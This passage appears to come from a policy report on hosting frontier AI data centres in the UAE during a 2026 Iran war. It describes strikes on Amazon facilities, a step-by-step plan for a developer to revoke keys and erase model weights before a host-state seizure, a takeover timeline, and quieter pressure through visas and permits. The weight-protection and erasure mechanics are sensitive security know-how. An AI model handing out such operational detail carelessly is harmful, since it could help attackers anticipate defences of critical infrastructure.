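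Amazon first expected recovery to take at least a day. In September it announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati data centers. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Oracle and Nvidia, both partners in Stargate UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the Stargate UAE campus itself in a video showing its location on a map, The Straits Times reported.

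A June 17 ceasefire collapsed after July 7, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Later that month, Iran said it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central site in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page, though Just Security also reported that missiles had hit Amazon's data centers there. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so an outsider could not judge the new damage by whether the service was working.

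The war also led foreign staff to leave. On March 2, the U.S. State Department ordered non-emergency U.S. government employees to leave the country, according to its *United Arab Emirates Travel Advisory* (2026). A drone had struck the American consulate in Dubai, according to *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war* (Kolodny, Elias and Palmer). An alert from OSAC (2026), the State Department's security service for companies, advised all Americans in the UAE to shelter in place, warned of crowded border crossings, and said that Oman and Saudi Arabia were still enforcing their visa rules. A second OSAC alert (2026) said that the embassy in Abu Dhabi and the consulate had closed. One company hired a charter firm to get about 1,000 people out, according to To Vima.

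Amazon's updates mention firefighters but not soldiers. But the UAE would have strong reason to send troops to a campus that Iran had threatened by name, and a developer would find it hard to object. The American staff would leave or stay indoors, and Emirati forces would guard the running machines. An AI site could come under the host's control this way without any hostile decision.

### The exit plan, in order

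1. **Triggers.** The developer writes down which events start the plan, such as an order for American staff to leave, the arrest of an employee, armed men at the inner door, or cameras going dark. A duty officer in the United States should be able to act alone. A false alarm that stopped a 200 MW site for six hours would cost about $3.3 million, which is little compared with the value of the weights.

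2. **Keys.** The key server in the United States refuses every machine at the site, and the developer cancels the site's access to its other systems. A server that has already decrypted the weights would carry on, so each server should also need a fresh permission every ten minutes and erase itself if none arrives. A shorter interval would be safer but would let brief network faults stop the run.

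3. **Memory and disks.** A GPU can overwrite its own memory in less than a second, and an ordinary processor needs a few seconds. Overwriting an 8 TB drive at 4 gigabytes per second takes 33 minutes, but if the drive has always been encrypted, destroying every copy of its key takes only a moment. Staff then cut the power. Memory chips can hold data for seconds afterwards, or for minutes if someone chills them. Cutting the power is also the fallback if the host has taken control of a server and can stop the erasure program.

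4. **Chips.** The developer can bar the chips from its own network but probably cannot stop them from working. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Breaking the servers by hand would take far too long. At five minutes each, 20 people would need 90 hours for the first 200 MW. If G42 owned the machines, those people might also be committing a crime.

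5. **Staff.** Everyone who is not guarding the inner area should leave at the first serious warning. The last team stays until the developer has confirmed the erasure, then opens the doors to anyone who insists. Nobody in the country should have to press the button, because the host could punish that person for destroying evidence.

6. **Continuing the run.** The developer restarts from a checkpoint stored in another country. If it suspects tampering, it should go back to one saved before monitoring failed, so it needs to keep old checkpoints. Saving one of 24 TB every day for 90 days would take about $54,000 worth of hard drives. The time to finish the run grows with the share of computing power lost:

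new time left = old time left ÷ (1 − share lost)

A run with 50 days left would need about 63 days after losing a fifth of its chips, and 125 days after losing three-fifths.

The developer should rehearse the whole plan, including a restart at the other site. A drill would show whether machines erase themselves and whether the stored checkpoints work.

### What stays in the host's hands

Even after a perfect withdrawal, the host would have the buildings, power supply, network equipment and chips. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle. Liquid-cooled racks are harder to move, but the host could use them where they stand. By the earlier estimate, the first 200 MW of computing capacity could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to train a large model.

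The United States could use sanctions to cut off spare parts, software updates and new deliveries. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 86% would still work after three years. Sanctions would make the site less reliable and prevent expansion, but they would not shut it down quickly.

The host would also keep anything it had already copied. It might have encrypted drives, records of power use, and whatever local employees remembered about the developer's methods. If it had secretly extracted a key months earlier, the exit plan would come too late to protect whatever that key unlocked.

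### A timeline for a military takeover

Suppose the United States and the UAE quarrel over chip deliveries during renewed Iranian attacks, and the Emirati army decides to secure the campus.

| Time | Event | Developer with fixed triggers | Developer that waits for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Washington orders non-emergency staff out | Checks its checkpoint at home; sends most staff away | Asks for advice |
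| Tuesday, 16:00 | A shelter-in-place order keeps the next shift from the site | Erases the newest weights; older models keep running | Keeps training with a tired crew |
| Wednesday, 02:00 | An army convoy reaches the outer gate | Cancels the remaining keys | Wakes its lawyers |
| Wednesday, 02:20 | The carrier cuts the fibre | Has nothing left to send | Can no longer reach its servers |
| Wednesday, 02:30 | Soldiers enter the data halls | Staff open the doors and leave | Staff leave machines that may still hold the weights |

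Both developers have 42.5 hours of warning. Erasing the weights takes less than a minute once someone gives the order, and confirming the erasure might take ten minutes. Even the half-hour after the convoy arrives would be enough to erase the weights electronically, though not to break the servers by hand.

The developer that waits has to rely on its servers' permissions, which expire after ten minutes. In the table, they expire just as the soldiers enter. If the soldiers had entered when the fibre was cut, the servers would have kept running for up to ten minutes, and copying readable weights over a fast link takes only 80 seconds. Encrypted computation might not stop engineers who had prepared on identical machines.

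In a long war, strict triggers can keep a developer's newest models out of a site for months. A developer that removed its newest weights on March 2, 2026, when American staff had to leave, and waited for the ceasefire would have kept them out of the UAE for 107 days. That is longer than many training runs, and the fighting resumed three weeks after the ceasefire. The site could have run older models in the meantime, but a developer that followed its own exit plan could hardly have trained a frontier model in Abu Dhabi in 2026.

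### Pressure short of seizure

A host can get much of what it wants without sending soldiers. It can delay the permit for the next building, find a fault in the fire certificate, ration electricity during a heat wave, hold spare parts at customs or withdraw a tax exemption. Each step would look like ordinary administration, so it would rarely trigger an exit plan or a contractual penalty. Some hosts may also have broader grounds to intervene, such as the security override in Saudi Arabia's draft law.

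Visas may be the most useful tool for a host that wants access. If about 100 people from the home state guard the inner area on tours of six to nine months, the developer needs 130 to 200 new visas a year. A three-month delay could leave posts empty, and an official might then suggest filling them with Emirati guards. The UAE's plan to spread out its campus would increase the developer's dependence on visas, because more sites would need more guards. The wider AI industry is also vulnerable to visa delays. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated there.

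The developer will be tempted to make concessions because each one costs far less than a stoppage. A month's shutdown of a 200 MW site would cost nearly $400 million in revenue, while letting a local engineer sit in the control room costs nothing that month. The developer should therefore set a minimum number of its own guards and remove the newest model weights whenever the number falls below that minimum, whatever the reason.

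The United States can also put pressure on the Gulf states, because they need American technology, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* pointed out shortly before the war. That dependence should discourage an openly hostile tax or power cut more than a quiet delay, which would attract little attention.

How well a developer can resist the host state's demands depends mostly on how much of its computing power is in that country. If losing the site would delay a training run by 13 days, the developer can refuse almost any demand. The host will know that a developer facing a 75-day delay will probably negotiate.
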